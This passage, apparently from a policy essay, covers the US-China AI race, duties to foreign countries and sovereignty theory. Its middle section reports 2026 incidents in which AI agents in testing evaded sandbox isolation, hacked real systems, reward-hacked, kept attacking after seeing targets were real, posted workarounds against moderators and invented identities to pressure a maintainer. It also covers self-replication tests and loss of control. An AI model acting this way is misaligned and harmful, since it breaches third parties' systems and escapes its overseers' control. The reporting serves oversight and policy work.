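Much of this evidence concerns companies. Anthropic's policy refers to competitors, and the company's closest competitors are American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critique arguing that the current race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) is mainly "between predominantly US-headquartered companies".

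Races between companies and races between countries need different remedies. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cut their testing to beat one another, the US government can make all three test for longer, so that none loses ground to the others. It doesn't need any foreign government's permission to do this. No government has authority over competing countries, so they have to reach an agreement and find ways to check that everyone is keeping to it.

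The two races overlap because a rule that slowed American companies would help Chinese ones catch up. If American models are seven months ahead, a rule that delayed them by three months would still leave them ahead, but a one-year delay might not. Concern about China catching up is therefore a better argument against a long American pause than against a few extra weeks of testing. Some rules, such as a duty to report accidents, would barely slow companies.

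Governments also compete through regulation. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that states shape their AI, privacy and copyright laws to favour national interests. If the laws differ, companies can move to the jurisdiction with the loosest rules, or they may face incompatible rules. He expects some countries with similar interests to agree on common rules, but thinks the large stakes will push others towards isolation.

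### Whether the United States and China are racing

In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputed the most dramatic account of the AI race, in which China is racing the United States to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and plans to use it to dominate the world. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he concluded that this account is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

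Many of the people who promote the idea of an AI race could profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives spread the idea through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the US military, told President Trump in an open letter that America had to win. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, but readers can check the public statements it cites.

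Critics writing in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, object to calling AI competition a race, because a race has a finish line and countries will keep adding to their military AI indefinitely. They also argue that AI knowledge leaks, so a country may have little time to exploit a lead before others copy its work. They quote a technology lobbyist who cited the race to argue against letting American states pass their own AI laws.

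The claim that the Chinese government is hurrying to build superintelligence in order to dominate other countries could be true even if the people making it profit from it. In 2017 the government said it wanted China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2025 the head of Alibaba described superintelligence as his company's goal. These facts show that China wants to lead in AI and that some Chinese companies share American ambitions, but they don't establish the claim about the government.

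Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says an actor races to AGI if it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before others. By that standard, a government that subsidizes factory robots to raise wages is not racing, even if its rivals do the same. The United States and China clearly compete over chips, exports and military technology, but the evidence that both governments are racing to AGI in this sense is much weaker.

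Talk of a race can push countries to compete even if it began as an exaggeration. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, but fear of this "missile gap" had already helped build support for a large American missile programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that the story of an AI race could also become self-fulfilling. If American leaders keep saying they intend to dominate China, Chinese leaders have a reason to speed up whether or not they had planned to.

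People who describe the AI race bear some responsibility for it. An executive who opposes a safety law by exaggerating China's AI progress may weaken protections at home and also frighten the Chinese government into weakening its own.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The two governments have begun to discuss some of the dangers. In late September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed in Washington to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said that the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry said that the talks would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

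Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before an incident channel could work, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to tell each other about. He expected one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

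Before the next meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries should use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. But on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US tightened its chip controls again. The new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

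Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition.

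The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep people involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also address a danger that Chinese researchers have raised. According to Semafor, they say AI is speeding up decisions and has "reduced the scope for diplomacy".

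Human involvement may be hard to verify. A general with ten seconds to approve a target that software has chosen is involved, but he may have no time to disagree. An outside inspector would need to see how the system works and how long officers have to decide, and armies usually keep both secret.

These agreements concern accidents and the use of AI in war more than the speed of development, but they could still indirectly reduce the pressure to race. A government that receives an honest warning about an accident has less reason to assume an attack and more reason to expect the other side to match its restraint. The chip restrictions have the opposite effect, because they give Beijing reason to believe that Washington wants to keep it behind. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen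 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Who is responsible for a rival's response

When B cuts its testing because A has a new AI programme, A can reply that B made its own decision. No one ordered B's officials to skip six months of tests, and they could have built a slower system or none. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a later person's free and deliberate act usually breaks the chain of responsibility. Someone who buys a fast car is not to blame if a neighbour wrecks his own car trying to keep up.

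The reply is much weaker if A has put B in danger. Hart and Honoré did not consider an act fully voluntary if a threat had forced it. A government that expects to lose its ability to defend itself has more at stake than the man with the car. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, which Iris Marion Young applied to relations between peoples, implies that A might limit B's freedom simply by gaining the power to interfere with B at will.

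Peter Dietsch's book on taxation, *Catching Capital* (2015), helps with cases that fall between envy and a military threat. He argues that tax competition undermines states' ability to choose their own budgets. Suppose companies in B earn $100 billion in taxable profits, and B taxes them at 25 per cent to raise $25 billion. A neighbour then cuts its rate to 10 per cent. If B keeps its rate and 60 per cent of the profits leave, it collects $10 billion. If it matches the cut and all the profits stay, it also collects $10 billion. B is legally free to choose either rate, but because of its neighbour's cut it can no longer raise the $25 billion its voters preferred.

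AI competition can remove a preferred option in the same way. B's voters may want both careful testing and a secure country, and A's programme may mean they can have only one. B still chooses, but its choice is weaker evidence of what its people want than it would have been before.

Dietsch accepts that a state may adopt some policies that affect others, depending partly on whether it would have adopted them if it could not attract other countries' tax base. A government that cuts taxes because its citizens want a smaller state passes this test, while one that does so to lure a neighbour's companies fails. The equivalent question for AI is whether a government would have made the same choice if it gained no advantage over its rivals. A programme to diagnose cancer earlier would easily pass, but a decision to skip safety tests to stay ahead of China would fail.

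The comparison with tax competition has limits, because a low-tax country takes revenue that another was collecting, while an AI leader may take nothing from anyone. Governments also give several reasons for most programmes, and outsiders may not be able to tell which one mattered. Some defensive programmes are justified even though they respond to a rival. For example, a country that faces frequent cyberattacks may have good reason to build better defences, even if attackers then work harder.

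B's excuse is also only partial. A threat may explain why B hurried, but B could still have warned airlines, kept its system away from civilian flight paths or asked A for talks. B's excuse is even weaker if its hurry harms people in country C, who threatened nobody. Similarly, individuals cannot use duress as a defence to murder under English law.

It would be strange to treat fear of a rival as a complete excuse, because both countries could use it and neither would be responsible for a disaster that both helped cause. American companies say they can't slow down because of China, and a Chinese official could say the same about the United States. In the two-country model, the risk would be zero if either country dropped out, so both are necessary causes. Each should answer for its own cuts in safety, and for any needless threats that pushed the other to make cuts too.

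### Countries outside the race

A country with no frontier developer may have little effect on the choices of countries that have one. Suppose a disaster in the first example would cost a third country, C, $100 billion. The 60 per cent risk adds $60 billion to C's expected losses. C can't reduce that risk by being careful, because it isn't developing frontier AI. It has no share in the prize that persuaded A to accept the danger, and it never threatened A or B.

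*America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) points out that most of the world has little say in how companies build, test and govern AI. Descriptions of the competition may make this worse. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) argues that describing AI as a contest between two powers may misrepresent how widely AI capabilities are spread among countries, and calls for more research from third countries' point of view.

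The race also creates ordinary difficulties for these countries. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Although the rule targets China, a Brazilian data-centre company may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American competitor in the same city doesn't need.

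Countries outside the competition also benefit from it, since Chinese developers publish capable free models partly to win users from American developers. But using a free model doesn't mean a country has agreed to let the developer skip safety tests, because the country would face the same risk of a worldwide disaster if it refused the model.

A few countries outside the race have some power over it. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Both could ask for safety commitments in return for supplies, though they would risk angering the United States, on which Taiwan in particular depends for its defence. Most other countries have nothing comparable to offer and are not included in the US-China dialogue.

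## AI agents that act outside their developers' control

Criminals and spies can direct an AI agent at a foreign target, but an agent can also reach one that nobody chose. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent a research question about public spending on medicine, and it broke into an Australian government website while looking for the answer. OpenAI had not released the model, so Australia had no chance to refuse it.

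### How an agent reaches a system nobody meant it to touch

An agent repeatedly takes a step towards its goal, reads the result and chooses the next step. The developer usually sets the goal but not the steps, because an agent would save little work if someone had to plan each one. The agent can therefore take a step the developer didn't foresee and reach a computer the developer never considered.

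Developers can tell an agent what is off limits, monitor what it does, and run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer that restricts what its programs can affect. But the instructions may leave out a case, the monitoring may raise an alarm only after the agent has finished, and someone may set up the sandbox wrongly.

An agent with an internet connection can reach a server in another country in the same way as one in the next building, without a border check. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet when it couldn't reach the fictional target in its test. Hardly any country could leave the internet without serious harm, so keeping an agent out depends mostly on the security of each computer.

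Rare failures add up because developers run agents so often. OpenAI has been searching billions of training and testing runs for this kind of behaviour. If one run in a million involved it, a billion runs would produce a thousand incidents.

### The incidents of 2026

The table lists the main incidents that came to light in 2026. An empty cell means that the victim's country is not publicly confirmed.

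| Developer | Stage | What the agents reached | Victim's country | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Testing | Non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, June | Australia | OpenAI's later review of its own records |
| OpenAI (US) | Testing | Dozens of Hugging Face servers and some private data, July | United States | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, and a security alert led OpenAI to its own agents |
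| OpenAI (US) | Not stated | A programming wiki, which agents used as a message board | | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI (US) | Testing | One real website | | Irregular, the firm running the test |
| OpenAI (US) | Training or testing | New South Wales government, around the end of September | Australia | OpenAI's live monitoring |
| Anthropic (US) | Testing | Systems of three organizations, from April | | Anthropic's review of its own records |
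| Google (US) | Testing | Systems of three companies, May | | Irregular told developers in July, and Google confirmed it after a press report |
| Meta (US) | Testing | One outside organization's systems | | Irregular told developers in July, and Meta disclosed it in August |
| Anthropic and OpenAI (US), in tests by the UK's AISI | Testing | GitHub and people who use it, July | | AISI's security monitoring |

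Only the two Australian cases have a confirmed victim outside the developer's country. Hugging Face is an American company. PBS reports that Anthropic did not name the organizations its models entered, and Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that the companies Gemini hacked have not been publicly identified either. The wiki is a borderline case because Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) calls it a German site, while Fortune (2026) calls it German-language, which could also describe a site in Austria or Switzerland. In AISI's tests, agents running in Britain reached an American company's website, but AISI has not said where the agents' targets live.

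Two is therefore the minimum number of cases. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that by 2 October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. Even if four fifths of them were American, more than 20 would be abroad.

Mistakes by one security firm, Irregular, also account for much of the table. Irregular, which Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* places in Tel Aviv, ran the tests behind the Google and Anthropic cases and one of OpenAI's. In tests for all three companies, a made-up target turned out to share its name with a real one. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) links Meta's case to Irregular as well. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had told it of related incidents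 at other developers in the same test environment, so agents from three companies may have entered the same victim's systems.

### What the agents were trying to do

Anthropic's models were doing hacking exercises that involved breaking into a mock network to find a hidden piece of text. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open, so the models had some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of an organization's live data.

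The models differed in how they responded to evidence that a target was real. Opus 4.7 noted the evidence in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. A newer research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it realized the company was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but says it would need more tests to be confident.

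The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and had not set them up to communicate with one another. The agents found ways around both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but also that the goal was to find a solution.

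The agents were looking for answers to a very difficult hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but many kept attacking Hugging Face because, according to the test's published description, graders also checked how a system had found its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the intrusion didn't raise their scores. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system pursues a higher score by means its designers never intended.

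AISI had given its agents internet access to measure what the models could do in conditions like those of a real attacker. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

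An error in AISI's instructions made some of the tasks look impossible to solve without going out of bounds. This only partly explains the behavior, because in some runs agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". A genie in a story may grant a wish in a way the wisher would have forbidden.

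### The Medicare portal

The agent in the Australian case was researching medical spending, the sort of work companies sell agents to do, rather than doing a hacking exercise. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, drawing on documents released in parliament, reports that early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

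Australian officials did not notice the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but the company took another 29 days to email a warning to a public inbox for security tips. Officials read the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw. They took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach and five days after OpenAI sent the warning.

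Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. It may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Albanese said the agent had met blocks that clearly meant "no" and had found a way around them. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agents' contact with three other Australian sites seemed entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

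By 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. That day, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary committee in Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

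OpenAI had improved its monitoring by the time of the hearing. Kwon said an alarm now went off if a model used the internet in an unintended way during a test. The alarm had let the company tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic told the same committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases.

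On 10 November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a government review of the breach. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Australia plans to make AI companies report such incidents and to create a regulator that can test models and impose penalties. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a reporting law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent such acts. It adds that the federal police had not investigated the June breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

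A reporting law could greatly shorten delays like the 83 days that passed before OpenAI warned Australia, but it wouldn't keep an agent out. Australia could also enforce it more easily against companies that want Australian customers than against a foreign laboratory that has none. Victims may sometimes prefer silence too. In a text message released in parliament, an Australian security official planned to ask OpenAI not to publicize the breach without mutual agreement. If other victims feel the same way, public lists of incidents will miss some.

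### Research that reaches abroad before release

In every incident whose stage is known, the agent was in training or testing, and no customer was using it. The main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was for internal research only, and the model that entered the Medicare portal was unreleased. Governments therefore can't assume that unreleased AI affects only their own people. Rocket tests can similarly drop debris on a neighbouring country before any launches have been sold.

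Rules that take effect when a product goes on sale come too late for this kind of harm. Italy could order OpenAI to stop serving Italians in 2023 because ChatGPT was a public service with Italian users. Australia could not give a similar order about a model it had never heard of. It could have protected the portal better, since the system was old and Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". But a country has thousands of old systems and can't know which one an agent will try.

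The developer's country has more control because it can require companies to restrict internet access during tests, monitor the tests live and warn victims promptly. AISI's security team stopped all the tests within an hour of noticing unusual traffic on 28 July. The tests had begun three days earlier, so live monitoring might have stopped the agents much sooner.

Testing is risky partly because developers and their partners turn off safeguards to find out what a model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. But banning such tests would also put foreigners at risk, because dangerous abilities might not be discovered until after release. AISI is continuing the tests with stricter network controls.

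Responsibility can be harder to assign when a test takes place outside the developer's country. An Israeli firm ran some of the tests on American models, and AISI ran others in Britain. If AISI's agent had got its malicious code approved, Britain would have been more directly responsible than the United States is for OpenAI's intrusions, because AISI is part of the British state and OpenAI is a private company.

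The incidents don't show that testing is more dangerous than ordinary use. OpenAI and Anthropic found many of them by searching their own training and testing records, and developers may see less of what their customers' agents do. The conditions also varied widely. Anthropic found trouble in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI, which had deliberately opened the internet connection, found it in 1 of every 12.

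### Larger losses of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. That is much worse than these incidents. The developers and testers in the 2026 cases could still stop their agents once they realized what was happening, though some realized very late.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. According to the February 2026 synthesis by Bengio and colleagues, some consider it implausible, others consider it likely, and a third group thinks the chance is modest but the harm would be severe enough to justify attention. Bengio and colleagues judge that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would enable a loss of control.

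Much of the disagreement concerns future systems that nobody can test yet. To stay outside its developers' control, a system would need the ability to evade or resist people trying to stop it, a tendency to use that ability, and access to computers where it could do so. An expert who expects all three will be far more worried than one who thinks developers can reliably prevent any one of them. The Hugging Face intrusion, which happened after the synthesis came out, is evidence that agents can get further than their developers intend, but much weaker evidence that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down.

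### Tests of self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself onto other computers would be much harder to shut down. AISI tests for this ability by breaking it into smaller tasks, such as obtaining computing power, copying a model's weights, and keeping the copy running. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the best models' success rate on these tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. However, it judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had not seen any model spontaneously try to copy itself.

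Success on separate tasks can overstate the danger because a real attempt would have to succeed at every stage. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of getting through each of four stages, only 13 per cent of its attempts would succeed (0.6⁴). At 90 per cent per stage, 66 per cent would succeed. Overall ability could therefore improve quickly after a long period in which most attempts failed. A real attempt would also have to get past the developer's defences. Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment in any of Anthropic's three incidents.

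If a harmful system did copy itself to other countries, its home country could not shut it down alone. If copies were running in 30 countries, and each country had a 95 per cent chance of removing every copy on its territory, the chance that all 30 would succeed would be only 21 per cent (0.95³⁰). Any copy that survived could spread again.

### Who would bear a worldwide disaster

If a disaster struck everyone in the world equally, about 96 per cent of the deaths would be outside the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people. Even for India, the most populous country, the share abroad would be more than 80 per cent.

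A real disaster might be worse in the country where it began. Suppose people in the country with 4 per cent of the population were five times as likely to die as people elsewhere. Its share of the deaths would be:

(4 × 5) / (4 × 5 + 96) = 17 per cent

The other 83 per cent would still fall abroad.

These proportions can make a government spend too little on prevention, even if it takes its own people's safety seriously. Suppose a disaster would kill 1 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 82 million, and a safety measure would reduce its probability by 1 in 10,000. The measure would save 8,200 lives on average, but only 328 of them would be in the country with 4 per cent of the world's population.

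If each life is valued at $10 million, the measure is worth $82 billion to the world and about $3.3 billion to that country. A government that counted only its own residents would refuse to pay $5 billion for it, though the world would gain more than 16 times that amount. This arithmetic shows who would bear a disaster but doesn't indicate how likely one is.

### Whether the incidents point towards catastrophe

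Sceptics see the 2026 incidents as limited security failures. Anthropic says its own cases were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Google also denies that its incidents were misalignment, and says its model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. Meta blamed a misconfiguration, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). Many of the agents exploited basic security weaknesses, and most caused little known harm. On this view, companies should isolate their tests better and everyone should fix weak passwords.

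Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave a broader version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and argue that people can keep control of AI with methods already used in other fields, such as limiting a system's access, monitoring it and building in fail-safes. If they are right, even many break-ins would be a reason to improve security but little evidence about the chance of a disaster.

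Companies have a commercial reason to prefer this explanation, because a badly configured test alarms customers less than a badly behaved model. It fits Google's incident fairly well, but OpenAI says that training may have reinforced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion, which it calls a "warning shot". The wiki case also involved more than a bad setup. Fortune reports that when moderators began deleting the agents' pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

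Some agents kept going when people tried to stop them, which is part of what worries those who expect a loss of control. For this to lead to a catastrophe, later systems would have to keep this tendency and become capable enough to defeat a serious attempt to shut them down, and developers' controls would have to fall behind.

The evidence on controls is mixed. OpenAI took 83 days to warn Australia about the June breach but no more than two days to report the later one in New South Wales. Some newer models also stopped when they recognized a real target. But live monitoring helps only if someone acts before the damage is done, and an agent may need far less than two days to cause it. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of its cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

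## Where a nation's sole right to decide ends

When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, Australia had good reason to complain, even though the breach did little harm, as far as is known. A support worker in Manila whose American client switches to a chatbot may lose a year's income, but she has a much weaker claim to stop the switch. Both effects cross a border. The path an effect takes, its size, and who can stop or refuse it are all relevant, but they aren't enough to determine whether a country had a right to cause it.

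### Why affecting outsiders is not enough

Under the all-affected principle, people should be able to influence a collective decision that affects them. If this is right, a country loses its sole right to decide as soon as its decision affects someone abroad. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of the principle's appeal to its simplicity. The political philosopher Anna Stilz (2024), in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, takes it to mean that affected people have a right to take part in the decision, by voting or through some other direct influence. Listening to them is not enough, because a benevolent monarch could do that and keep all the power.

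Stilz borrows a counterexample from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Four men propose marriage to a woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four and anyone else who hoped to marry one of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Giving the men smaller votes in proportion to their stake doesn't help, because they should have no vote at all. She does owe them some consideration, such as refusing them kindly.

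Some defenders of the principle respond by restricting it to the most important effects. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle*, limits it to effects on people's self-determination and self-development. But as Stilz points out, marrying the person he loves is surely part of a man's self-development, so the restricted principle would still give the men a say in whom the woman marries. She may decide alone because the decision is hers, however much the men care about it.

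Organizations have similar rights. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016. They outnumber its students and faculty, so if they could vote on admissions, they would probably admit themselves. The Navajo Nation may choose which language its elementary schools teach in, though English teachers and textbook sellers have money at stake. These rights have limits. Harvard may not reject applicants because of their race, and parents may choose between piano and programming lessons but may not leave a child uneducated.

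Altman and Wellman (2009), in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice*, make a strong case for giving countries wide discretion of this kind. They imagine two parents whose neighbours would make better decisions about the children's schooling. The neighbours still may not overrule the parents, because doing so would wrong them, and no improvement in the schooling would make up for that. Altman and Wellman think outsiders likewise may not overrule a legitimate state's decisions, even mistaken ones. Interfering would wrong the state's members, since a state has no welfare of its own. They also think a legitimate state has no duty to hand over powers to international institutions, even if the world would gain a lot from it.

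Altman and Wellman's argument supports national control of AI better than the one Kratsios made in New Delhi, because it doesn't depend on who would decide best. Kratsios mostly argued that countries understand their own needs better than a distant authority would, and that argument fails wherever the distant authority understands them better. On Altman and Wellman's view, if a country buys software for its schools that foreign experts consider useless, the experts can say so, but they have no right to stop it.

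### Limits on a country's discretion

A state has the sole right to decide only if it respects other people's rights. Altman and Wellman call a state legitimate if it protects its members from "substantial and recurrent threats" to a decent life, such as torture and arbitrary imprisonment, and doesn't impose such threats on outsiders. Stilz similarly argues that a people may affect outsiders without asking them, but may not significantly harm them or threaten their essential rights.

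Neither limit depends on elections. Altman and Wellman deny that there is a human right to democracy, and Stilz thinks a state without it can be legitimate if it protects basic rights and its institutions reflect what its people want. On both views, China's treatment of the Uyghurs could deprive it of the right to run its own AI policy, but its lack of competitive elections would not by itself do so.

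Harm can end a country's sole right to decide without crossing a border, and crossing one isn't always enough to end it. Altman and Wellman argue that a state where widespread or systematic abuse takes place has no claim to keep international courts out, whether or not the abuse affects other countries. They reject the justification lawyers have often given for international trials, that atrocities send refugees and economic damage into neighbouring countries.

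The theory is less helpful when a generally decent state undertakes one dangerous project, because legitimacy is a judgment about the state as a whole. It seems extreme to say that a country loses its right to govern itself because one of its laboratories is reckless, but equally odd to say that the laboratory is nobody else's business because the country treats people well in other respects. Laegaard, in *Territorial Rights, Political Association and Immigration*, finds a comparable gap in Altman and Wellman's account of immigration. He argues that a state's legitimacy and its members' freedom of association aren't connected in the way needed to justify control over who enters. Stilz's limit applies to particular decisions, so it is easier to apply to the laboratory.

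### Consideration or a vote

Stilz distinguishes between foreigners asking a government to consider their interests and look for a fair balance, and foreigners asking for power over the decision. Almost every moral theory supports the request for consideration. The all-affected principle is controversial because it also grants power over the decision.

She illustrates the difference with factories in Peru whose pollution blows into Bolivia. One remedy is to let the citizens of both countries vote on the emissions. But she puts Peru's population at 30 million and Bolivia's at 10 million. If everyone voted and every Bolivian wanted strict limits, the pollution would still continue if more than two thirds of Peruvians supported the factories, perhaps to protect jobs. An international commission might protect the Bolivians better if it heard representatives of both sides and let them appeal its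 rulings, even though neither public would vote.

The foreigners affected by a nation's AI often outnumber its citizens. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a vote of everyone an American model might affect would let foreigners decide almost everything about it. Stilz gives an example of what can go wrong when a larger group outvotes a smaller one. Suppose that in 1945 the United States had annexed its occupation zone in Germany after a joint referendum in which Americans outvoted Germans. The Germans would not have governed themselves, even though their votes counted equally.

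In a worldwide vote each person would also have almost no influence. Stilz compares this to a large group of diners voting on what each of them will eat, when each would have more control by ordering for themselves. She thinks people govern themselves when they share a commitment to their institutions and to ways of settling disagreements, and the world's population shares little of this. But she doesn't claim to have refuted global democracy. She leaves open the argument that denying people a vote treats them as inferior, and she accepts that voters may one day understand distant countries much better.

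There is also a middle course between considering foreigners and giving them votes. In Benvenisti (2013), *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti compares the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate surrounded by rivers or deserts. Today, he says, it is more like owning a small apartment in a crowded building with two hundred families. He argues that governments hold their power partly in trust for people outside their borders. Benvenisti, in *AJIL Symposium*, lists the minimum that follows:

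- Governments must consider the interests of foreigners when they make policy.
- They must give foreigners whom their policies affect a voice in the process.
- They must accommodate foreign interests when this costs them nothing, and may have to accept some cost in a catastrophe.

A government may give people in other countries a voice and still put its own citizens first. For a new AI model, the developer's government might do this by publishing the safety plan, accepting comments from abroad and explaining why it rejected any of the main ones.

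Christopher McCrudden, in *AJIL Symposium*, agrees that states have duties beyond their borders but doubts Benvenisti's reasons. One is that all people have equal moral worth, but McCrudden says Benvenisti never explains why they do, which makes it hard to tell what duties follow. He also sees no historical evidence that humanity ever authorized states to hold territory on its behalf.

His other worry is that the duty covers too much. It applies to any decision that may harm outsiders, so it would apply to Britain's debate about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights, because that debate may encourage governments with much worse records to defy the human rights court. It also binds weak states, so Haiti would owe Americans the same consideration that the United States owes Haitians. A small country's health ministry can't hold an international consultation whenever it buys diagnostic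 software. This is a good reason to make the duty proportionate to the likely effect, but it hardly excuses the few governments whose companies build frontier models.

McCrudden would rather base duties to foreigners on self-interest, promises or membership of a shared community. Promises are a firmer basis where they exist, but the United States has made few binding promises about AI to countries without a frontier developer. The idea of trusteeship has gained some official recognition. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, argues that a 2025 International Court of Justice opinion on climate change supports his theory. The court used the phrase "trustees of humanity" about fairness between generations, so the opinion only weakly supports a duty to consult foreigners about AI.

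### Domination without interference

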